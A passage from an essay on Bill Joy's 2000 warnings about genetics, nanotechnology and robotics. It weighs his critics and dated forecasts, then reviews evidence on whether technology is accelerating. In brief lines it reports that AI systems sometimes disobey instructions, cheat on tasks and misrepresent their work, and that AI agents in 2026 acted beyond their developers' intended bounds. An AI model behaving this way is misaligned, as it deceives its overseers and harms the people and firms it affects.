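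The effect of this mechanism depends on who owns the land and energy. If demand from robots raised their prices, the owners would get richer, and people with only their labour to sell would be in trouble first. Everyone would be in trouble only if the robots came to own property themselves, or if the human owners lost control of theirs.

At a Stanford debate in April 2000, according to Salon, Moravec argued that such machines would be a higher form of evolution and that people should be proud to bring them about, even if it wiped humans out. Joy answered that human change had long been cultural rather than genetic, and that societies could choose what they wanted. Most Western countries, for example, pay for a social safety net, though business would be more efficient without the cost. In organism.earth's transcript, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec, however, puts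 the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero," because even a tiny improvement lets one competing company grow at another's expense.

### Drifting into dependence

The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most described another way people could lose control. The reader learns only on the next page that its author is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage.

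Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, then considers what happens if people let the machines make their own decisions. In his account, people let machines make one decision after another because the results are better, without deliberately handing over power or having it seized. Meanwhile society becomes so complex that people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. By then people would depend on the machines to survive, so they couldn't simply switch them off.

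Kaczynski also considers what happens if people keep control of the machines. A small elite would then run the large systems of machines and no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity. A kind one would keep everyone healthy and occupied, but Kaczynski thinks these people would have no more freedom than domestic animals.

When Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about people merging with robots, and he may have been right about that. But gradual change doesn't remove the worry about dependence, because in Kaczynski's scenario people come to depend on machines through small changes that they welcome. A better answer is that people could keep the skills they need to take over again, as airline pilots do by practising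 flying by hand. But practice takes time and money, so an organisation under pressure from its rivals has a reason to skip it.

### Where the speed comes from

None of these fears involves a research feedback loop, although Joy took from Kurzweil the premise that technology was accelerating. He comes closest to describing one with the robot that makes evolved copies of itself. But he doesn't claim that each generation would be better at designing the next, which Good's intelligence explosion depends on, or that each would arrive sooner.

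Kurzweil and Moravec expected "bootstrapping, leapfrogging, positive-feedback progress" to carry machines past human intelligence, according to the webcast page for the Stanford debate, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*. Joy's essay instead treats computers mostly as tools that people use to redesign the physical world, augmenting scientists rather than replacing them.

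Joy attributes the speed of change to other causes. Computing gets cheaper at the pace of Moore's law, and replicators multiply without further help. Profit attracts investment, and he expected molecular electronics to become so lucrative within the decade that money would pour into the rest of nanotechnology. Competition then makes it hard for anyone to slow down.

He also expected less acceleration than Kurzweil did. In *Libération* he wrote that the next hundred years would bring as much progress as the last thousand. Much of that millennium's technical progress came in its last two centuries, so his forecast falls far short of Kurzweil's, which was twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

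Acceleration mainly affects the dates in Joy's argument. Kurzweil recalls a panel at Harvard where a Nobel Prize-winning scientist said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away and therefore nothing to worry about. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress. But he believed the rate was doubling every decade, so the same work would take only 20 or 25 years. If the rate rose smoothly, it would take about 30. The replicators would be just as dangerous in 2100 as in 2030, but people would have seventy more years to prepare.

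The table shows what each fear needs and what would change if machines took over research and it ran away.

| Fear | What it needs | What runaway research would change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | Cheap design tools and a way to make the organism | The tools could arrive sooner |
| Gray goo | Assemblers that can feed on the natural world | Assemblers, if possible at all, could arrive sooner |
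| Robots outcompeting people | Robots that do most work better and more cheaply | The robots' lead could grow faster |
| Dependence on machine decisions | Machines that decide better than people, in a society too complex for people to run | People could lose the ability to take over sooner |
| Institutions falling behind | Technology that changes faster than law and custom | Governments could have very little time to respond |

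Only the last of these fears is about speed itself. Joy told Walker that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture, though he didn't explain how he got the number. His example in *Libération* was copyright law, which was struggling with the music-sharing program Napster. Human programmers built Napster with existing technology, so institutions can fall behind even without machine researchers, though a runaway would make the problem much worse.

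Joy could therefore be right about the dangers even if machine research failed. Good's explosion could also happen even if nobody ever built an assembler, and evidence that gray goo is impossible would have no bearing on whether machines can improve their own designs.

### The atomic scientists

Joy's main historical evidence is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos, feared that Hitler might get nuclear weapons. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists thought the effort should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because he said the United Nations, which was about to be formed, ought to know that such weapons existed. Joy found this reason strange and thought the project more likely continued because of momentum, since the first test was close.

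The physicists went ahead with that test despite an early worry that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy writes that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and that the physicist Edward Teller later said he had ruled out such a fire entirely. Within a month of the test, American bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Plans for international control failed, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the bomb was dropped because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no."

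The history supports one part of Joy's case well, because able people who understood the danger carried on after their original reason for the work had gone. We can't infer from a single case how often this happens, but one case is reason enough not to rely on scientists to stop if their work gets too dangerous.

The Manhattan Project comparison is much less useful as a guide to who could stop GNR. One government ran the Manhattan Project and could have ended it with an order, but nobody has that power over thousands of companies and laboratories. Kurzweil argues that nanotechnology is the end result of thousands of projects that each make something a little smaller, rather than a single field. Joy conceded much of this. He wrote that the situation in 1945 was simpler, since people could separate military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well and could detect tests by their radioactivity.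 But conditions in 2000 favoured restraint in one respect, because no war was forcing anyone to hurry.

The makers of the atomic bomb also had more warning than Joy expected people to have with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). The last step to the bomb was large and difficult, but he thought the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication might come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal had. The nuclear arms race is evidence about competition between people, but we can learn little from it about research by machines, because a bomb doesn't help design the next bomb.

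Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, mentions another nuclear comparison, between Joy's essay and Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. *The Invisible Future* describes the letter as one of the earliest expressions of doubt about nuclear technology, since it called for "watchfulness" and, if necessary, quick government action. But Einstein also recommended speeding up American uranium research, and his letter helped start the programme that built the bomb.

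## How have Joy's fears and forecasts held up since 2000?

Kurzweil, Freeman Dyson and the philosopher Max More objected mainly to Joy's remedy, relinquishment. Other critics disputed the danger itself. The earliest were John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, who replied within weeks that Joy had failed to take society into account.

### Reactors, crops and tunnel vision

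Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, compared Joy's essay with 1950s forecasts that every home would have its own nuclear power plant. Their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), mentions experts who in 1974 expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. The country ended up with about 100. Reactors worked, but protesters, regulators and worried neighbours slowed their spread. Forecasters who looked only at the technology did not foresee this, a failing Brown and Duguid called "tunnel vision."

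Genetically modified crops were their recent example. The industry had looked unstoppable until consumers boycotted its products and protesters challenged its patents. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize was found where it wasn't allowed.

They also accused Joy of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million," as if every step after the first were easy. A short protein fragment that copies itself is a very long way from a robot species. Nothing can copy itself without suitable surroundings. An aquarium seaweed, for example, spread across the sea floor off France because the habitat suited it and had no predators. People can change the surroundings, as they did when they fought disease with sanitation and health codes.

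Reactors and crops are poor guides to Joy's worst case, though. Both need permits, investors and customers, so opponents can apply pressure at many points, whereas someone making a weapon in secret needs no customers. The social forces that stopped the household reactor didn't stop the hydrogen bomb. And despite the boycotts, farmers now grow modified crops on far more land than in 2000.

Brown and Duguid thought that containing a self-replicating threat would almost certainly be easier than using one to destroy society. Chan and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person. A society could organise as Brown and Duguid hoped and still act too late to prevent enormous harm.

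Brown and Duguid's other argument was that a warning can help prevent what it predicts. Thomas Malthus calculated that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Brown and Duguid wrote that Malthus had helped to prevent the future he predicted, but by their own account the main reasons were better farming and smaller families, which owed little to his warning.

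### Would the software ever be good enough?

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, accepted Joy's arithmetic on computer speed. In *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000), he wrote that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But people would have to write the software that made it intelligent, and he saw no evidence that they could.

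If anything, he wrote, software showed a "reverse Moore's Law," becoming slower and more bloated as chips improved. Ten years earlier his laptop had needed an hour to index his files, and his new, far faster one had to run overnight. He gave several reasons:

- A problem twice as large usually takes much more than twice as long to solve.
- The parts of a computer improve at different rates, so the slow ones hold up the fast ones. Disks, for example, had grown faster than the connections to them.
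- Programs are brittle. They break before they bend, and the larger they get, the more effort goes into making old pieces of code work with new ones.

Joy made a similar complaint in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a *Wired* interview (Reiss, 2003). He said that personal computers ran 25 times faster than the supercomputers of thirty years before, "and yet the software isn't 25 times better."

Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, would grow large and fast enough to rewrite its own operating system. He doubted it because, in every system he knew, the parts that could change quickly couldn't change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

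His colleagues were closer to the truth. Developers now write a training program, and the computer adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the network does its task well. More computing power then produces better software fairly directly, without anyone writing the intelligent part by hand. Lanier had allowed for something like this, saying only that Moore's law would not be enough "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements." Those achievements came, and AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

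He was right to worry about reliability. Chan and colleagues report that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. The programs Lanier complained about usually failed by crashing, so the user at least knew something was wrong.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*, introduces four letters in which the two men argued about this.

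Smalley had first imagined an assembler as a device that builds with single atoms. To control a reaction, it would need many tiny fingers to hold many atoms at once. But the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would bring reactive molecules together in the right position for ordinary chemical reactions to occur. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, already work without fingers.

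Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said these work only in water, and chemistry in water cannot produce steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He argued that a self-copying machine that depended on water-based chemistry could therefore never make a radio or a laser. If Drexler had in mind some equally precise chemistry without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was.

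Drexler then described a factory without enzymes. Conveyors would carry molecules to positioning devices, which would keep them away from the wrong partners and hold them against the right ones until they reacted. The factory would assemble small parts into larger ones, up to products of everyday size. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

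Smalley's claim about water was the weakest part of his case, since chemists make many things without water, including silicon crystals. In a 2004 letter included in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. Drexler co-founded the institute, so it was not a neutral source. But The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, also judged soon after the exchange that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

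However, surviving criticism is much easier than building the device. Drexler had calculations and simulations, but only laboratory work can show how long Smalley's list is. More than twenty years later, nobody has built an assembler. This is some evidence for Smalley, but it is weaker than it looks because Drexler had said that success would take a large, coordinated engineering programme, and no one has carried one out.

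### What became of gray goo

Smalley thought the self-replicating machine that had frightened Joy couldn't exist, and by the end of these letters Drexler had written that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots."

Drexler's early illustration of replication included a limit. He imagined a replicator that copies itself every thousand seconds in a bottle of chemicals. After ten hours there would be 68 billion replicators, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, except that the chemicals would have run out long before. Outside the bottle, a replicator would have to live on whatever it found, as bacteria do. Ralph Merkle, who worked with Drexler on designs for molecular machines, wrote that it was difficult enough to design something that copies itself under controlled conditions, let alone something as adaptable as a living thing.

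In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators, because a desk-sized factory could do the work more efficiently. Drexler said that year that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo," which had raised fears that hindered ordinary research. That summer, Britain's Royal Society concluded that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators.

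All of this makes an accident much less likely, but it does little to stop someone from deliberately building destructive replicators, if they are possible. Drexler came to regard arms control as a far bigger problem than gray goo.

### Four forecasts with dates

Joy expected molecular electronics to "mature quickly" and become hugely profitable by about 2010, but circuits made of single molecules are still laboratory devices. Chipmakers still use light to print transistors on silicon, which has lasted well beyond the 2010 limit that Joy once expected.

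Joy also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely" by about 2020. That date has passed as well, and Chan and colleagues still list atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that very fast AI progress might bring forward. One miss doesn't prove that "quite likely" was a bad estimate. The two forecasts were also not independent, because Joy expected profits from molecular electronics to pay for the rest of nanotechnology.

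The forecast of a millionfold gain in computing by 2030 has four years left, and we can work out roughly how it is going. A fast personal computer in 2000 had a 1-gigahertz Pentium III processor, which could do at most about 4 billion calculations a second. A top consumer graphics card in 2026, Nvidia's RTX 5090, can do about 105 trillion of the same kind:

105 trillion ÷ 4 billion ≈ 26,000

That is a doubling about every 21 months. Joy's pace of 18 months would have given a gain of about 165,000-fold by now. If the actual pace continues, the gain will be a little over 120,000-fold by 2030, about an eighth of what he forecast, and will reach a million-fold around 2035.

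The gain in computing speed since 2000 depends heavily on what one counts. Nvidia advertises about 3,400 trillion operations a second for the much cruder arithmetic that AI programs can use, which would already put the gain at roughly 840,000 times. That comparison is generous, because the Pentium's calculations were far more precise. Programs that must run one step at a time have gained much less, since processor clocks are only about six times as fast as in 2000.

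Joy seems to have lost some confidence in this forecast. In 2003 he told Reiss that Moore's law might end around 2014. Doubling every 18 months from 2000 until then would have produced only about a 650-fold gain.

AI companies put many chips to work on one problem, so the exact figure for a home computer matters little. Forty of those graphics cards provide the millionfold increase Joy forecast, and large data centres have many thousands of chips. Joy was right that enormous computing power would be available well before 2030, even if his timetable for a single machine was too fast.

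His last dated forecast was that an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030. Many experts thought this was absurd. Brown and Duguid report that specialists at a 2000 conference on humanoid robots collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. Brown and Duguid themselves wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities, language or common sense of a five-year-old.

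On language and reasoning, Joy's date now looks much better than their scepticism. Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Robots are further behind in physical ability. No robot can do the range of physical work that an ordinary adult can, and none can build a copy of itself from raw materials, which was the "small step" that worried Joy most.

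### Does knowledge alone arm individuals?

A year after Joy's essay, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the letters, acting alone. This supports Joy's fear of dangerous individuals, but the man the FBI identified had years of training and a government laboratory, not just knowledge.

AI allows a more direct test, because a chatbot can give a beginner expert knowledge at almost no cost. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This fits Joy's concession to Walker that genetic engineers still needed laboratory experiments.

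The trial is only partly reassuring. With 153 participants, it could have missed a modest effect, and it used models from mid-2025, which are old by this field's standards. The participants were also novices, so the results are weak evidence of how much AI could help a trained biologist.

Anthropic is more cautious about its newer models. It has one risk threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel kinds. Its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) agreed but doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

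These judgements don't contradict the trial, because Anthropic is deciding how careful to be with a new model, while Hong and colleagues measured what beginners managed to do with older ones. Together, they suggest that expert knowledge is getting easier to obtain, but that practical skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025.

Joy worried less about software, writing in 2000 that runaway copying in a computer network could at worst disable machines or take down a network. In 2003 he told Reiss that people were lucky nobody had released a virus that erased disk drives. Attackers have since released such malware, most famously NotPetya in 2017, though Western governments blamed the Russian military rather than an individual. Chan and colleagues recount that in 2026 AI agents acted outside the bounds their developers intended, and that those affected included another company. Such incidents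 are closer to Joy's fear of machines slipping out of control than anything nanotechnology has produced.

### What Joy has said since

"I stand by everything I wrote," Joy told Reiss in December 2003, shortly after leaving Sun. He wished that online readers of the essay could more easily tell his words from Kaczynski's. He had also written two book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of September 2001. The second proposed remedies, but he held it back because they didn't satisfy him. He doubted that people would discuss the dangers properly until there was "a really big accident, and maybe not even then."

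Joy's tone later softened. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, sums up a later talk with the line that people can't pick the future but can steer it. Joy also spent some years investing in clean energy. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE* reproduces the abstract of a more recent talk at Berkeley, in which Joy was to cover computing from 1975 to 2025 and offer "some thoughts on managing technology" and on the future of AI. The accompanying biography describes him as an investor in and unpaid adviser to an AI company.

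| Joy's forecast or fear | Outcome by December 2026 | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics highly profitable by about 2010 | Wrong; silicon chips continued instead | Whether single-molecule circuits will ever compete |
| Breakthrough to assemblers by about 2020 | Has not happened | Whether they are possible, and whether AI could speed up the work |
| Computers a million times as powerful by 2030 | About 26,000 times for a consumer machine on like-for-like arithmetic; far beyond a million for a data centre | How fast consumer chips will improve by 2030 |
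| Intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Software does some expert research tasks; robot bodies lag well behind | Whether robots can catch up in four years |
| Gray goo | No free-living replicator exists, and Drexler regrets the term | Whether someone could build one deliberately |
| Knowledge alone lets individuals cause mass destruction | AI help made no significant difference to novices in a laboratory trial | What newer models could do, especially for trained people |

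## Has technology been accelerating so far?

Joy's dates depended on Kurzweil's premise that technology was speeding up. That premise is plainly true over the last ten thousand years but much harder to defend over the last seventy. In that time computers have improved at a very fast but roughly steady rate, and productivity growth in the United States has slowed.

### Kurzweil's charts

Kurzweil's best evidence is the falling price of computing, and other data support the basic trend. The economist William Nordhaus (2017) found in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014.

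Kurzweil also claimed that the rate of improvement was rising, but that claim has failed since 2000. On his fitted curve, the doubling time should have shrunk from 14 months in 2000 to about 10 months now, making computers roughly 80 million times as powerful. By the most generous count, a top consumer machine today is only about 840,000 times as powerful as one from 2000. Kurzweil measured computing power per thousand dollars, but the machines' prices don't differ enough to account for the gap.

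Kurzweil's other chart plots turning points across the whole history of life, such as the first cells, farming and the computer. The gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. To avoid relying on his own choice of events, Kurzweil used other people's lists. One came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, who had combined thirteen sources into what he called "canonical milestones," according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*.

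Using many lists doesn't solve the main problem, which is that people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian names the most important event of the last ten years, the last hundred and the last thousand. The gaps between these events will shrink about tenfold toward the present, whatever happened. A historian using the same method in 1900 would have found runaway acceleration then too.

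Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his milestones. He fitted an S-shaped curve and put its steepest point at around 1990, so change should already be slowing. He argues more generally in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that every real exponential is part of an S-curve. That is probably right, but it doesn't help much in predicting when growth will slow. A quantity on the standard S-curve that has reached 1% of its ceiling grows only 1% more slowly than a pure exponential, so it is hard to estimate the ceiling from early data.

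In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update written two decades after his original forecasts, Modis noted that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. His S-curve put the next one at around 2033. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet. If AI's breakthrough came in the early 2020s, it came a few years later than the exponential predicted and about a decade earlier than the S-curve predicted. Neither curve has been properly tested, because there are so few milestones and Modis himself decides what counts as one.

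In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner counted many more events, some 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology. He divided the number in each period by the world's population and found that the rate peaked in 1873. But the world had about five times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so innovations per person could fall by four-fifths without the total falling. Historians may also need time to recognise which recent inventions matter.

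### More people, more ideas

Population is a cruder measure of technology than a list of inventions, but it depends less on opinions about which inventions mattered. For most of history, better technology mainly meant more food, which allowed more people to live. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used population to look for technological acceleration over a million years.

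His simplest model has two assumptions. First, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, so the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Second, population rises until the available technology can feed no more, so people multiply in step with technology. Putting the two together, with *p* for population and *k* for a constant, gives

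(dp/dt) / p = k·p

In words, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so growth is super-exponential. The figures in this table come from Kremer, except the last row, which gives rough current values.

| Date | Population | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 1,200 years |
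| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 210 years |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | about 0.85% | about 80 years |

Kremer found that, across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates in his simplest test, and 62% when he gave longer periods more weight.

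The fit is good over very long periods but poor over shorter ones. By Kremer's figures, population grew faster between 1000 and 500 BC than in any later period before AD 1000, even though the number of people had roughly quintupled by AD 1000. The early figures are rough estimates from archaeology. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an author who had modelled the same kind of data wrote that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may add little to plain argument.

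Kremer's second test compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another when the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and nearly five people per square kilometre. The Americas came next, with cities and elaborate calendars but only 0.36 people per square kilometre, and then mainland Australia, with 0.026. Tasmania lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools, while the population of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

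Kremer calculates a 1 in 24 probability that the four regions that still had people would fall into this order by chance. That is suggestive, but large regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain much of the pattern.

### Jumps instead of a curve

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson estimated the world's total output over two million years and found that steady growth with a few sudden jumps fitted those estimates better than continuous acceleration.

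In the version he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years once they farmed. The doubling time for industry is about six years, but the world economy was doubling only about every 15 because, in his model, the change from farming to industry was still under way. His curve missed the data by an average of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best curve that runs to infinity. Some of that advantage comes from having more adjustable numbers, which let a curve fit the data better whether or not it describes the cause.

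The jumps in Hanson's model help explain the centuries that Kremer's equation fits poorly. Hanson's model doesn't predict that growth would speed up between 1000 BC and AD 1000, because nearly everyone was farming throughout that period.

Hanson then estimated that if another jump were as large as the earlier ones, the world economy would double every one to two weeks. He called this a "remarkably precise estimate," but it rests on three past jumps, one of them in the growth of animal brains. His other model, which fits almost as well, gives a doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The timing of the jump is even less certain. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as the hunting or farming era, the next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996.

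### Friday, 13 November 2026

Kremer's equation, like Solomonoff's, reaches infinity at a definite date, and he built on the 1960 forecast by von Foerster and his co-authors, who had named the day. They used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population might overcome its environment instead of exhausting it. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, and the best fit was

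N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the date in years. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, the population doubles each time half the remaining years pass.

The formula differed from the historical estimates by only about 7% on average. It also predicted population well for a generation after 1960, as this comparison in billions of people shows.

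| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway to the date, the population was still ahead of the forecast. So for over thirty years, anyone who checked the formula against a census would have found its predictions, if anything, too low.

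But the loop behind the growth had already begun to break. In that loop, people had ideas, the ideas produced more food and other goods, and these allowed more people to live. Ideas still made the world richer, but the extra wealth no longer led to extra people. From the 1960s the population growth rate fell, mainly because people were having fewer children, as the Albanian fact-checking organisation Faktoje (2024) explains. Kremer had included this in the fuller version of his model, in which incomes rise when technology improves faster than population can grow, and people choose smaller families when incomes are high.

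Some economists infer that machine researchers could restore the feedback loop, because better technology can lead to more machine researchers even if it does not lead to more children. AI Impacts also suggests, in *Historical economic growth trends*, that limits that depend on human biology might not hold once machines can replace human labour. Ord shows that in a standard growth model, progress slows when the number of people is fixed, but growth faster than exponential becomes possible again when improvements in AI also enlarge the research workforce.

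History partly supports this inference. It suggests that technology can accelerate for thousands of years when ideas lead to more thinkers and those thinkers produce more ideas, and that the acceleration stops when ideas no longer lead to more thinkers. It doesn't establish that machines would restore this loop strongly enough to restart the acceleration.

### Looking for warning signs

Nordhaus thought that an approaching economic runaway should be visible in ordinary statistics. His model divides the inputs to production into labour and "information capital," such as computers and software. He assumes that information capital improves rapidly while the number of workers stays the same.

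The outcome depends on how easily firms can replace people with computers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on computers, which keep improving, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, the need for labour limits growth, however cheap computing becomes. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and let information capital improve by 10% a year. After about seventy years, growth was too fast to fit on the chart.

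He then checked American data, mostly up to about 2014, for six signs.

| Sign of an approaching runaway | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear, with an elasticity close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No. It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
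| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No. The ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital is a growing part of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Hidden gains from computers show up in other industries | No |

Nordhaus counted growth of more than 20% a year as a singularity. He extended the two positive trends, a method he calls primitive, and concluded that a singularity was at least about a century away.

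These results are strong evidence against the idea that cheap computing alone was already speeding up the economy, but they are much weaker evidence about machine researchers. In Nordhaus's model, computers improve at a constant rate and do not work on improving themselves. Growth speeds up because firms use more of them. Because research employs only a small part of the workforce, machines could also take over much of that research before national statistics changed noticeably.

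### What steady progress costs

Nordhaus found that productivity growth had slowed, although the number of researchers had risen enormously. Bloom and colleagues measured that mismatch using research productivity, which is research output divided by the number of researchers. They measured output as a percentage improvement, such as the yearly rise in crop yields, and calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

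| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 years |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | 21 years at the faster fall |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 years |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | 10 to 19 years |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.7% | 12 to 116 years |
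| US economy, 1930–2015 | about −5% | 13 years |

The ranges come from different ways of counting research. For crops, the smaller falls come from counts that include work on pests and weeds. For diseases, one figure is based on scientific publications and the other on clinical trials. Across the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. It also fell at more than 85% of the companies examined.

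The pattern has exceptions. Research on cotton became slightly more productive by the broader count. Research on some cancers became considerably more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then declined in productivity. This suggests that progress in a field can get easier for a while after a discovery opens new lines of research.

An OECD review of the debate found considerable agreement that steady percentage gains have needed more and more research. There is less agreement on whether this means ideas are getting harder to find. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as normal. Chips had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made them more than 30 million times as dense. Each new doubling adds as many components as all the earlier ones put together, so it isn't surprising that it takes more people. This is a fair objection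 to the word "harder," but the next doubling still takes more research than the last.

The cause of the slowdown is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, accept that progress has slowed relative to the resources going into it. The number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by the available measures stayed constant or slowed. But they doubt that science is simply running out of easy discoveries, because new tools keep opening new fields. They put more weight on how research is read and rewarded. Researchers can read only so many papers, so as more are published, attention shifts towards work that is already famous, and universities reward people for publishing often rather than for taking risks.

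If new ideas are getting harder to find, machine researchers will face the same difficulty as people. If the problem is academic careers and crowded journals, machines could escape it because they don't need tenure, but they could also make it much worse by writing millions more papers for people to read. The chip figures are evidence that careers and journals aren't the whole explanation, because chipmakers profit from better chips and have little reason to reward papers for their own sake.

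### Why both sides can use the same figures

Kurzweil's supporters point to half a century of exponential progress in chips, and his critics point to an eighteenfold rise in the research needed to sustain it. Both are right, because the percentage rate of progress stays the same if the number of researchers grows about 7% a year while their productivity falls about 7% a year. A chart of chip progress shows the steady exponential growth but not the increase in research behind it.

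The same reasoning helps reconcile Bloom and colleagues with Kremer, who found that more people meant faster growth. Kremer shows that growth would still have accelerated in ancient times even if inventions brought diminishing percentage gains, because better technology supported more people, and so more inventors. In the twentieth century, research effort grew at a fairly steady rate for other reasons, mainly government and company funding, so technology grew at a steady rate at best.

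Bloom and colleagues express the rising difficulty with a number called β. In their model, the time technology takes to double in the long run is β times the time research effort takes to double. For chips, β is about 0.2, and research effort doubled roughly every ten years, so chip density doubled every two. For the whole economy, β is about 3.4, so if research effort doubles every 13 years, technology doubles about every 44.

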